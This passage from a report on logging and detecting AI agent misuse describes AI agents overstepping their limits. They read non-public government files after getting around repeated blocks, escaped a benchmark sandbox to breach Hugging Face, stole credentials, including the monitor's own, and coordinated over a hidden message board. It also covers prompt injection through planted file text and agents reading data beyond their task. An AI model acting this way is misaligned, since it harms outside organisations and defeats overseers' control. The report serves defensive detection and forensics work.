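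Storing references avoids making a second copy of the data. References work well for input files if the company keeps old versions, but they work for the summary email only if the email system keeps a copy. Redaction can also remove the evidence, since an attacker could put the planted instruction in a field that the software replaces with "[customer name]".

For sensitive tasks, it is better to keep hashes, references and basic facts in the tamper-evident log and store the full content separately, encrypted. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this with a different key for each event, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just the keys for those three. However, anyone who obtains the key for the whole batch can derive the key for every event in it.

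Keeping the content outside the chain also makes deletion possible. If a customer's address were part of entry 2, erasing it would break the chain just as changing 301 to 58 did. If entry 2 contains only a hash of the encrypted content, the company can destroy the content or its key and the chain still passes verification. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one event's key isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can recompute the event's key. A random key for each task would be simpler. Destroying the key for refund-7f3a would make that task's text unreadable without affecting other tasks' text.

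The same property makes accidental loss dangerous. An investigator can learn almost nothing from a valid hash of lost content, so the company needs to back up the encrypted content and the keys in separate places, and should test the backups by restoring one old task. It should also log who opens the content, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend for exports of audit evidence.

### Legal duties to log and to delete

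The EU AI Act's specific logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in products covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that writes refund reports would probably not count as high-risk.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
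|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | In practice the provider, which has to build a compliant system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including those relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system in its work | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a suitable period, and at least six months |

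Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires. A company that builds a high-risk agent under its own name and uses it internally can be both provider and deployer.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products, but the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

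Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. It also doesn't require a company to keep every prompt in full. A provider could comply with a log that an administrator can silently edit, but it would be poor evidence in a dispute.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to personal data in agent logs, whether or not the system is high-risk. It covers organisations established in the EU, and others that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Three of its rules bear directly on an audit log:

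- Under Article 5(1)(c), a company may process only the personal data that its purpose requires. Copying the whole identity file into a trace is hard to justify if a reference would do.
- Article 5(1)(e) limits how long a company may keep data in a form that identifies people. It sets no number of months, so the company has to choose a period and be able to defend it.
- Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Exceptions cover data that the company needs to meet a legal obligation or to deal with legal claims.

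The analyst's name, requests and working hours are personal data too. A company that collected them for security can't assume it may also use them to judge her performance. Hashes and encrypted text may remain personal data if the company can still link them to someone. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR in every case.

Both laws can apply to the same log. Six months of logs would have covered the 84-day delay in the Australian case, but a duty to keep event logs for six months does not justify keeping every customer's details for six years. A company could keep the hashes, task IDs and file references for a year and the encrypted content for six months, and keep records longer only for tasks under investigation.

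## Detecting misuse from the records

An intact log of the refund task helps only if a person or program notices the read of the identity file. The company in the logging-cost example runs 10,000 tasks a day, and its staff can examine only a few closely, so it needs a way to choose which.

### Four kinds of misuse

The read at 10:42:07 could have come about in four ways, and each calls for a different response:

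- **Stolen credential.** An outsider copies the agent's temporary credentials and uses them from another machine. The company has to revoke them.
- **Misled agent.** The agent follows the planted sentence in an order file. The company has to remove that text and find every other task that read it.
- **Forbidden purpose.** The analyst wants customers' addresses for herself and asks the agent to fetch them. The agent worked as designed, and the company has to deal with the analyst.
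- **Unprompted excess.** Nobody asked for the identity file, but the model opened it anyway because customer ages seemed useful for the report. The company needs narrower permissions or a different agent.

The storage log may look identical in the last three cases. The agent's trace is what separates them.

| Kind of misuse | Agent's trace | Cloud log | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | No span for the read | Often an unfamiliar network address, or reads after the task ended | A script that tracing missed |
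| Misled agent | An instruction in a tool result, before the agent changes course | The usual address and role | Unprompted excess, if the trace has no tool results |
| Forbidden purpose | The request asks for the data | The usual address and role | Unusual but legitimate work |
| Unprompted excess | Neither the request nor any tool result asks for the data | The usual address and role | A misled agent, if a reviewer overlooks the instruction |

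An investigator can show that an agent exceeded its task unprompted only by ruling out other explanations, which requires a full record of the model's input. If content capture was off, nobody can tell whether the agent acted unprompted or followed a planted instruction.

One kind of misuse can also look like another in the records. A thief with the analyst's login could ask the agent for the addresses, and the trace would make the analyst look guilty, so the company should check her sign-in records before accusing her. The analyst could also type an instruction into an order's comment box herself and blame a customer.

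### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a search that a security product runs on new log entries every few minutes. The security software company Elastic publishes many of its rules. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* (2026) takes CloudTrail entries as input and matches those with these values:

```
service     bedrock.amazonaws.com
action      CreateAgent
outcome     success
identity    IAMUser or Root
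```

Companies usually deploy agents through automated pipelines that run under a role. If someone creates an agent with a personal user account or the root account instead, they might be an intruder setting it up to send data out. Creating an agent this way triggers a low-severity alert, with a risk score of 21 out of 100, and a checklist for the analyst on duty. The analyst checks whether the agent's name matches a known project, what its instructions contain, and whether it can call code in another AWS account.

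The rule will detect a developer who creates an agent by hand but miss an intruder who does so with a stolen role session, because Elastic excluded role sessions to avoid too many alerts from legitimate deployments.

This rule would not match anything in the refund task. Adding the rest of the set would not help either, because none of the 17 Elastic rules for Bedrock on detection.fyi, a catalogue of detection rules, checks which files an agent read. Most of them cover configuration changes or misused keys. Two of them search for credentials or suspicious phrases, but only in the caller's prompt, and the planted sentence reached the model through a file.

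A rule can also cover less than its name suggests. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* (2026) looks for changes to the document collections that agents search, where an attacker might plant instructions. The calls that add or delete documents directly are data events, which are not logged by default, and Elastic warns that without them the rule misses the main route for this attack. According to its description, the rule finds the first such change by a given identity, but the published settings look for the first change in an account in seven days. An intruder's change would therefore raise no alert if a data engineer had changed any knowledge base in the same account in the previous seven days.

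For the refund agent, the company would have to write its own rule:

```
action      GetObject
object      begins with customers/
role        RefundAgentRole
```

This rule would raise one alert for the refund task, whichever kind of misuse was behind it. It needs data events and protects only the listed folders, so it would not cover a copy of the identity file in the reports folder. A rule that flags any read outside the task scope (A − S) avoids that problem, provided the company declared a scope.

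### Baselines of usual behaviour

A baseline is a record of what a principal normally does. A program collects a few weeks of the principal's log entries, works out which resources the principal uses and how often, and produces an alert or a risk score when new activity differs from the baseline.

The simplest rules check for new behavior. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* raises a high-severity alert when an AgentCore role calls an AWS service it hasn't called before. Agents on AgentCore normally call only a few services, so a first call to Secrets Manager suggests that someone has stolen the role's credentials. CloudTrail logs the thief's calls under the agent's own role, and the rule relies only on which service was called to tell them apart.

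The rule would miss a thief who used the refund agent's credentials to read the identity file. It applies only to role names that begin with "AgentCore-" or contain "BedrockAgentCore", and RefundAgentRole does neither. Renaming the role to match wouldn't help, because the refund agent uses S3 every day, so S3 wouldn't count as new.

Microsoft builds a baseline for each agent identity in Entra and flags spikes in sign-ins and access to unfamiliar resources. It also flags failed access attempts and sign-ins on behalf of a user whose account is already at risk. That last signal could help clear the analyst if someone had stolen her login. All of Microsoft's detections for agents currently run offline, so a security team cannot rely on them to stop the first misuse. According to Datadog's *Entra Agent Id* (2026), a team can monitor agent identities in much the same way as service principals.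 This is convenient, but an agent's behaviour is usually less regular than a backup job's.

A baseline of volume is nearly useless for the refund task. Suppose refund reports read 240 files on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and the company sets the alert at three standard deviations:

```
score for this task  = (241 − 240) / 30  = 0.03
alert threshold      = 240 + 3 × 30      = 330 files
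```

The agent could have opened 90 customer files without triggering an alert. A baseline of the file names a role normally opens works better, because the identity file would be new to the role. But if the same role also handles refund disputes, which require customers' identities, the file is already part of its normal behaviour.

False alerts increase as tasks become more varied. If 5% of tasks legitimately open a folder that is new to the role, 10,000 tasks a day produce 500 false alerts. The company can raise the threshold, but that also lets real misuse through. Separate baselines for refund reports and refund disputes would make misuse somewhat easier to distinguish from normal work, though each baseline would draw on less history. Any misuse during the learning period also becomes part of the baseline.

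Sensitivity labels help detect misuse that activity counts miss. Snowflake's *Defending Your Enterprise at the Speed of AI* lists alerts for unusual transfers and excessive downloads, as well as one, still in private preview, for sensitive data that someone fetches through an agent. Fetching a single labelled file is enough to trigger that kind of alert.

### Models of action sequences and provenance

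Opening the identity file might be normal in one sequence of steps and suspicious in another. Some detectors therefore learn whole sequences.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, use only the tool calls that pass through a gateway, with their inputs, outputs and order. The company doesn't need access to the agent's prompts. TraceAegis works as follows:

1. It arranges the tools in levels, based on the order in which normal runs call them. Tools that runs call in either order share a level.
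2. It splits each normal run into short units that follow those levels. A medical triage run that sends a patient to two departments becomes two units.
3. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics.
4. For a new run, TraceAegis checks whether each unit has occurred before and then whether its conditions hold. It flags the run if either check fails.

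Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent. Each had 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the rest had a familiar order but inconsistent content, such as an ear, nose and throat referral for foot pain.

| Method | Clinic: abnormal traces caught | Clinic: flags that were right | Purchasing: abnormal traces caught | Purchasing: flags that were right |
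|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 77.7% | 94.0% | 75.7% | 95.0% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| TraceAegis with Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 72.2% | 71.3% | 76.7% |

In a separate trial, a technology company's internal attackers altered a working agent's sequence of steps 140 times, and TraceAegis caught 132 of the alterations. Liu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for the company's normal runs.

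The reported accuracy figures are consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. If so, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal clinic traces (3.3%) and 21 of 300 normal purchasing traces (7%). *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) objects that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. It also mentions a supervised detector based on OpenTelemetry traces that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data.

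For the refund task, the gateway would log two program runs, a report and an email. If some normal reports also take two programs, the order of these steps wouldn't be unusual. TraceAegis would then have to detect that the second program's text names a customer file or that the email goes outside the company. The company could make this easier by adding the reads from the storage log as separate steps.

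*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a provenance graph that records where each argument in a tool call came from. The agent reports these sources, which is weak evidence, so Agent-Sentry also searches the text of untrusted files for the argument values. If the agent attributes an email address to the user but the address appears in an order file, Agent-Sentry counts the mismatch against the call.

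Each action then goes through up to three checks. First, a classifier trained on labelled runs uses 17 features of the graph to estimate the probability of an attack. It allows actions below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above, and passes the rest to the second check, which uses a list of sensitive values, such as recipients, from earlier legitimate runs. This check can allow an action but not block it. If the action is still in doubt, a language model compares it with the user's request.

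The main test used 5,380 traces from seven agents, and 2,081 of the traces contained a successful prompt injection. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and let 96.4% of benign runs finish. Only 3.1% of actions reached the language model. A version with handwritten detectors in place of the trained classifier blocked 95.3% of attacks but let only 89.3% of benign runs finish. Results were worst for the GitHub and shopping agents, whose ordinary work takes many values from text written by outsiders. Wang and colleagues list Agent-Sentry as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

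Agent-Sentry is meant to block actions live, but Sequeira and colleagues tested it by replaying recorded traces, and an auditor could do the same. In the refund case, it would skip the read of the identity file because it checks only actions with lasting or outside effects. It would probably block the email, since the address came from a customer's comment, no earlier run had used it, and the analyst never asked for it. If she had typed the address into her request, the email would probably go through, because Agent-Sentry treats the user as trustworthy.

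### When the tools or the company change

A detector can do well on the agents it was trained on and fail elsewhere. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces, and evaluated them by AUROC. This is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked run a higher score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

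Abbasi and colleagues hid some tool names at test time to imitate new tools. Once about half the tool calls involved an unknown tool, the detectors that used tool names did no better than a simpler one that ignored them, and they did worse as that share rose. When the researchers applied the detectors to recorded runs from AgentDojo, none did better than guessing, with scores of 0.47 to 0.52.

Several of the detectors had learned to associate attacks with short tool results, which are typical of attacked runs in AgentDrift. An attacker could exploit this by making the planted text longer. Adding 1,200 characters to it cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77% to 3%, although the test did not check whether the longer text would still mislead an agent.

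Abbasi and colleagues tested their own detectors and one reimplementation, not the released versions of TraceAegis or Agent-Sentry. Their results are still a good reason to test any trained detector on the company's own traces, and to repeat the test whenever an agent gets a new tool.

### Review of whole trajectories by a language model

A language model can also read the request and the agent's steps in sequence, then judge whether the steps serve the request. It needs no history of the agent's past behaviour. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to recognise abnormal runs, and trained a specialised model that also locates the faulty step.

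Abbasi and colleagues had more success with AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta. The prompt contains the user's request and each step the agent has taken, and a model judges whether the newest step serves some purpose that did not come from the user. The prompt leaves out the results of tool calls, so a sentence planted in an order file would not reach the reviewing model directly.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer, AlignmentCheck flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of normal ones. On AgentDrift, it flagged 87.4% of attacked runs and 31.3% of unattacked runs. AgentDrift includes harmless runs that resemble attacks, which may explain part of the higher false-alarm rate. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the AgentDojo result may be optimistic.

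Snowflake, a cloud data company, applies trajectory review to its own agents:

1. Software replaces identities with aliases and redacts sensitive data. If a final scan still finds any, the session fails and does not go to the model.
2. It splits long sessions into overlapping pieces and keeps the event IDs, so that a reviewer can find the original entries.
3. A triage stage selects suspicious items and sends them to a separate adjudication stage.
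4. The software combines the pieces into one result per session. A reviewer confirms it, marks the work as authorised or asks for more context, and has to give a reason.

Model errors and malformed replies count as failures, so a crashed review can't pass for a clean one. In October 2026, Snowflake reported the outcome of a detailed review of 610 flagged internal sessions:

| Outcome | Sessions | Share of flagged sessions |
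|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs additional context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Much of the authorised work consisted of security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which involve many of the same steps as an attack. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions turned out to be misuse, the confirmed share would rise only to 8%. Snowflake had designed the detector to catch people misusing agents, but the 21 confirmed cases also included agents that did more than they were asked. In some of the confirmed cases, other controls had blocked the attempt.

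These figures don't show how much misuse the detector missed, because it had selected all 610 sessions itself. They don't give its false-alarm rate either, since Snowflake doesn't report how many sessions the detector screened. Snowflake cautions that the figures don't measure accuracy in production.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would help show how much misuse the detector misses, but only a little if misuse is rare. If a reviewer read 3,000 of them and found no misuse, the rate among unflagged sessions could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Testers can get an answer sooner by staging misuse and counting how many cases the detector catches, but only for the kinds of misuse they thought of.

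A reviewing model would probably flag the refund task. It would have the analyst's request, the text of the program that opened the identity file, and the outside address, but these would not show whether the address belonged to the company's auditors. Snowflake therefore calls for the reviewer to see evidence of authorisation and requested scope before a case goes further.

The reviewer also needs the tool results to tell whether planted text in them misled the agent or the agent overstepped on its own. But that text could mislead the reviewer too, for instance by claiming that the compliance team has approved the export. An employee who patiently spreads a forbidden job over ten ordinary-looking tasks is even harder to catch, because reviewing each session separately may reveal nothing wrong.

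### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy is a file or credential that no task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. The company might put a file of invented customer records named customers/identity-full-export.csv beside the real one and leave a decoy AWS key in a configuration file on the agent's machine. It can detect reads of the file and calls made with the key using two fixed rules, without a baseline or a declared scope.

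The decoy key should be valid but belong to a user with no permissions, because CloudTrail doesn't log requests with invalid credentials. The decoy file works only if data event logging is turned on. The alert rules should also exclude backup jobs and indexing programs, because they open every file.

Decoys are good at catching people or agents who search widely. If one file in 1,000 is a decoy, someone who copies *k* files at random opens at least one decoy with this probability:

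```
1 − 0.999^k

k = 1        0.1%
k = 100      10%
k = 1,000    63%
k = 5,000    99%
```

The refund agent opened only one extra file, and opened it by name, so a decoy file would almost certainly not have exposed the read. Adding a fictitious customer's record to the real identity file would not have exposed the read either, but it could have revealed the leak if that record had appeared in the email.

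A hit on a decoy doesn't identify the kind of misuse. If the agent's trace has a span for the read, the agent opened the file, but the investigator still has to find out why. The reason may be innocent, since an agent asked to tidy a folder may open every file in it. If the trace has no span for the read, a stolen credential becomes more likely. In the PocketOS case, a decoy key would have raised an alarm only if the agent had tried it before the real one. Even then, CloudTrail would have delivered the entry minutes after the deletion, which took nine seconds.

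### Ten misuses in a million tasks

The share of alerts that are real depends on how common misuse is, as well as on the detector. At 10,000 tasks a day, the company runs one million tasks in 100 days. Suppose ten of them involve misuse, and a detector catches 90% of misuses and wrongly flags 0.1% of other tasks:

```
true alerts    = 10 × 0.90           = 9
false alerts   = 999,990 × 0.001     = about 1,000
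share true     = 9 / (9 + 1,000)     = 0.9%
```

In general, if misuse occurs at rate π, and the detector has detection rate D and false-alarm rate F:

```
share true = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)
```

One person could handle the resulting ten alerts a day, but about 111 would be false for every real one. A real alert would arrive only every 11 days, and the reviewer could easily dismiss it along with the false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one task in 111,000.

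Published detectors are far from even 0.1%. Applying their test results to the same million tasks gives this:

| Detector and test | Misuses caught, of 10 | False alerts | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 9.6 | 33,000 | 330 |
| Agent-Sentry with the trained classifier | 9.7 | 36,000 | 360 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 8.8 | 38,000 | 380 |
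| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 9.0 | 173,000 | 1,730 |

The tests used different agents and attacks, so readers can't use the table to rank the detectors. Detectors may also recognise a company's routine work more easily than a benchmark's. Still, 330 alerts a day would take more than 80 hours to review if each took 15 minutes.

The papers' headline results don't show this because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. In the team's own tests, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 produced about 12 false alerts for each true one when 2% of sessions were attacked. That attack rate is 2,000 times higher than the one in the example here.

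A declared task scope can cut the number of tasks the detector has to check. Suppose 10,000 of the million tasks contain an out-of-scope read, and those include eight of the ten misuses. Running the same detector on only those tasks would give 7.2 true alerts and 10 false ones. These figures are probably too optimistic, because unusual tasks are harder to classify. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. The table therefore includes a row with three times the false-alarm rate.

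A second review could also remove false alerts. The table assumes one that keeps 90% of true alerts and rejects 95% of false ones.

| Procedure | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Misuses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all tasks | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Only tasks with out-of-scope reads | 7.2 | 10 | 42% | 2.8 |
| The same, with triple the false-alarm rate | 7.2 | 30 | 19% | 2.8 |
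| All tasks, then a second review | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 1.9 |
| Out-of-scope reads, triple rate, then a second review | 6.5 | 1.5 | 81% | 3.5 |

Each step makes the alerts more believable but misses more misuse. The scope filter drops every task that stayed within scope, such as one in which the agent emailed order data to an attacker. A company that uses the filter should therefore have a separate rule for messages to outside recipients.

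A second review also helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two similar models read the same trace, a permission check that misled one will often mislead the other. A reviewer who can also look up the change request or ask the employee's manager has new evidence. Snowflake's review used such evidence, about authorisation and outcomes, and cleared 561 of the 610 sessions.

For a few very sensitive files, the company may not need a detector. If only 40 of the million tasks read the identity file outside their scope, a person can examine all 40, which is fewer than one every two days.

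## What the 2026 incidents show about detection and reconstruction

The refund company owns both the agent and the data, so its investigator can compare the agent's trace with the storage log. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing got into other organisations' systems. At first, nobody could compare the two sides' records, because the developer had the agent-side record and the other organisation had only its own server logs.

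### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a web portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics. An internal OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending read files there that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the steps from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

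| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads non-public files | 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 84 |
| They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 15 September | 88 |
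| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | Nine days after the email | 92 |

The agent got in when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after that date.

At least 29 of those days came after OpenAI had documented the access. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, Information Age reports. He now thinks it is better to tell people early with partial information. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

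According to the email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The test file could help an investigator, because a write can leave traces on a server even if nobody logged it.

Unlike the refund agent, which read the identity file without being refused, the agent in this visit apparently was refused. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was repeatedly blocked until it found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A simple rule that counts refused requests might have caught this, provided the portal logged them and someone was watching.

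The agency seems not to have noticed the breach itself. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. After receiving the email, the agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability by testing for it, which showed that someone could have got in this way but not that the agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate is helping with a forensic investigation, but the published accounts don't make clear what the portal's own logs contained. The public description of what the agent read therefore rests on OpenAI's record.

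### Reading 50 petabytes after the fact

OpenAI found the Medicare access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could find the June access only because it still had a record of that run.

Shortly before the inquiry, OpenAI said its models were helping to review about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the processors that run AI models, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. That is about $3 per GPU per hour, or at least $15 million every 30 days. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

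These costs are far higher than the $150 a month that the company in the logging example would pay to have 150 million reads delivered to a bucket. The two are not directly comparable, since OpenAI is reading full transcripts with language models and the $150 covers only the delivery of short entries. Still, the difference suggests that keeping records is much less expensive than reading them months later without knowing which ones matter.

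The findings of a retrospective search are also provisional. When the government announced the Medicare breach, it knew of three other Australian websites that OpenAI's agents might have interacted with. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described that contact as apparently normal use of public information. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government sites, some of it not public.

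### How Hugging Face noticed

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be solving ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, inside an isolated environment.

In this incident, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and several of those signals together pointed to an intrusion. The disclosure was published on Thursday 16 July and dated the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July at the earliest, about two days after the agents first obtained credentials from one of the company's servers.

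The agents had spread through several internal clusters over the weekend. Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had previously taken longer to reach someone.

The agents had been working from a rented sandbox on another company's infrastructure. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox, which victims rarely manage to do. According to the account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, and matched them with its own logs from its API and the servers that process datasets.

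The recovered log is incomplete. Hugging Face deciphered most of the agents' encrypted material, but the log covers only what passed through one sandbox, and OpenAI later found that the agents had used other routes. Hugging Face could still use the log to assess the extent of the damage. It concluded that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark, and that the only customer records they read were operational data about searches.

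Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. By its account, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A company that plans to investigate its agents with a hosted model should test the model on logs that contain attack commands before an incident.

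### How the trail led to OpenAI

Hugging Face had a detailed record of the intruder's actions but did not know whose agents were responsible. It reported the attack to law enforcement and said publicly that it did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

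The names in Hugging Face's logs would not have helped much to identify the attackers, because the agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. A log entry could contain the name of a user who had nothing to do with the attack.

The connection came from the other side, and partly by accident. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI describes what happened:

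- On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related activity on OpenAI's research systems. This activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and OpenAI got in touch again.

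The two companies then compared their evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also seen the address of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside platform. Each match alone could have had another explanation, but together they were convincing.

This is the same work as joining a trace to a cloud log, except that people did it by hand across two companies with no shared identifier. They finished nine days after the agents first got credentials from Hugging Face's server, and the work depended on both companies having kept the right details. It could have taken much longer if the agents had not set off an unrelated alert on 19 July.

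### The alerts before the attack

OpenAI had both kinds of record for one part of the incident because it ran both the agents and the store they used. Its test agents fetched software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and they also used it to post messages to each other. The refund company is in a similar position, since it runs its agent and owns its buckets.

The warnings were there weeks before the attack:

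| Date | What OpenAI had seen | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the store to communicate | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
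| 5 July | An alert after the store failed, then evidence that someone had gained administrator access | Staff took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new alert | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and created a new message board | The attack on Hugging Face began three days later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act seems more important. On 27 June, the responders found the right evaluation and understood that its agents were communicating through the store. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of this when it rebuilt the store in early July. More detailed logging would not have made the significance clear to them.

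The logs had the same weakness as the refund company's, because many of the research workloads shared one credential for the store. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had used it to gain administrator access.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that finally led to the discovery reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI's timeline shows what the agents did before anyone stopped them:

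| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen cloud credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | They control the machine beneath the package store | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | An agent completes its benchmark task | 5 h 31 min |
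| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs | 5 h 34 min |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but an agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with later evidence.

OpenAI has since expanded its live monitoring. A model now reads agents' reasoning and tool calls during training and evaluations, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also adding decoys and programs that regularly test whether the controls work.

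Meeting those targets on 19 July would have stopped the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the secrets. The change in the default probably matters more than the speed. In June, the agents kept running because nobody thought the evidence was strong enough to stop them. Under the new rule, they stop unless someone can show that the alert is wrong.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length, but it is easier to build a monitor for an attack that has already been studied. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. It gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor, and with agents running at this scale, even a low rate could cause enough pauses to annoy researchers,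 who might then push for a higher threshold.

### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering the actions and written reasoning of a single agent.

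Few investigators have had agent-side evidence this rich, and METR could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board joined the attack. But the records had several gaps.

| Gap | How large it was | How METR dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | Transcripts had only approximate start and end times | It estimated the times and checked the method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI |
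| Missing steps | Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and an unknown share ended early | It traced 100 sampled messages to their source and estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Messages elsewhere | Agents also used other parts of the store and outside services | It judged from the transcripts that these held a small minority |
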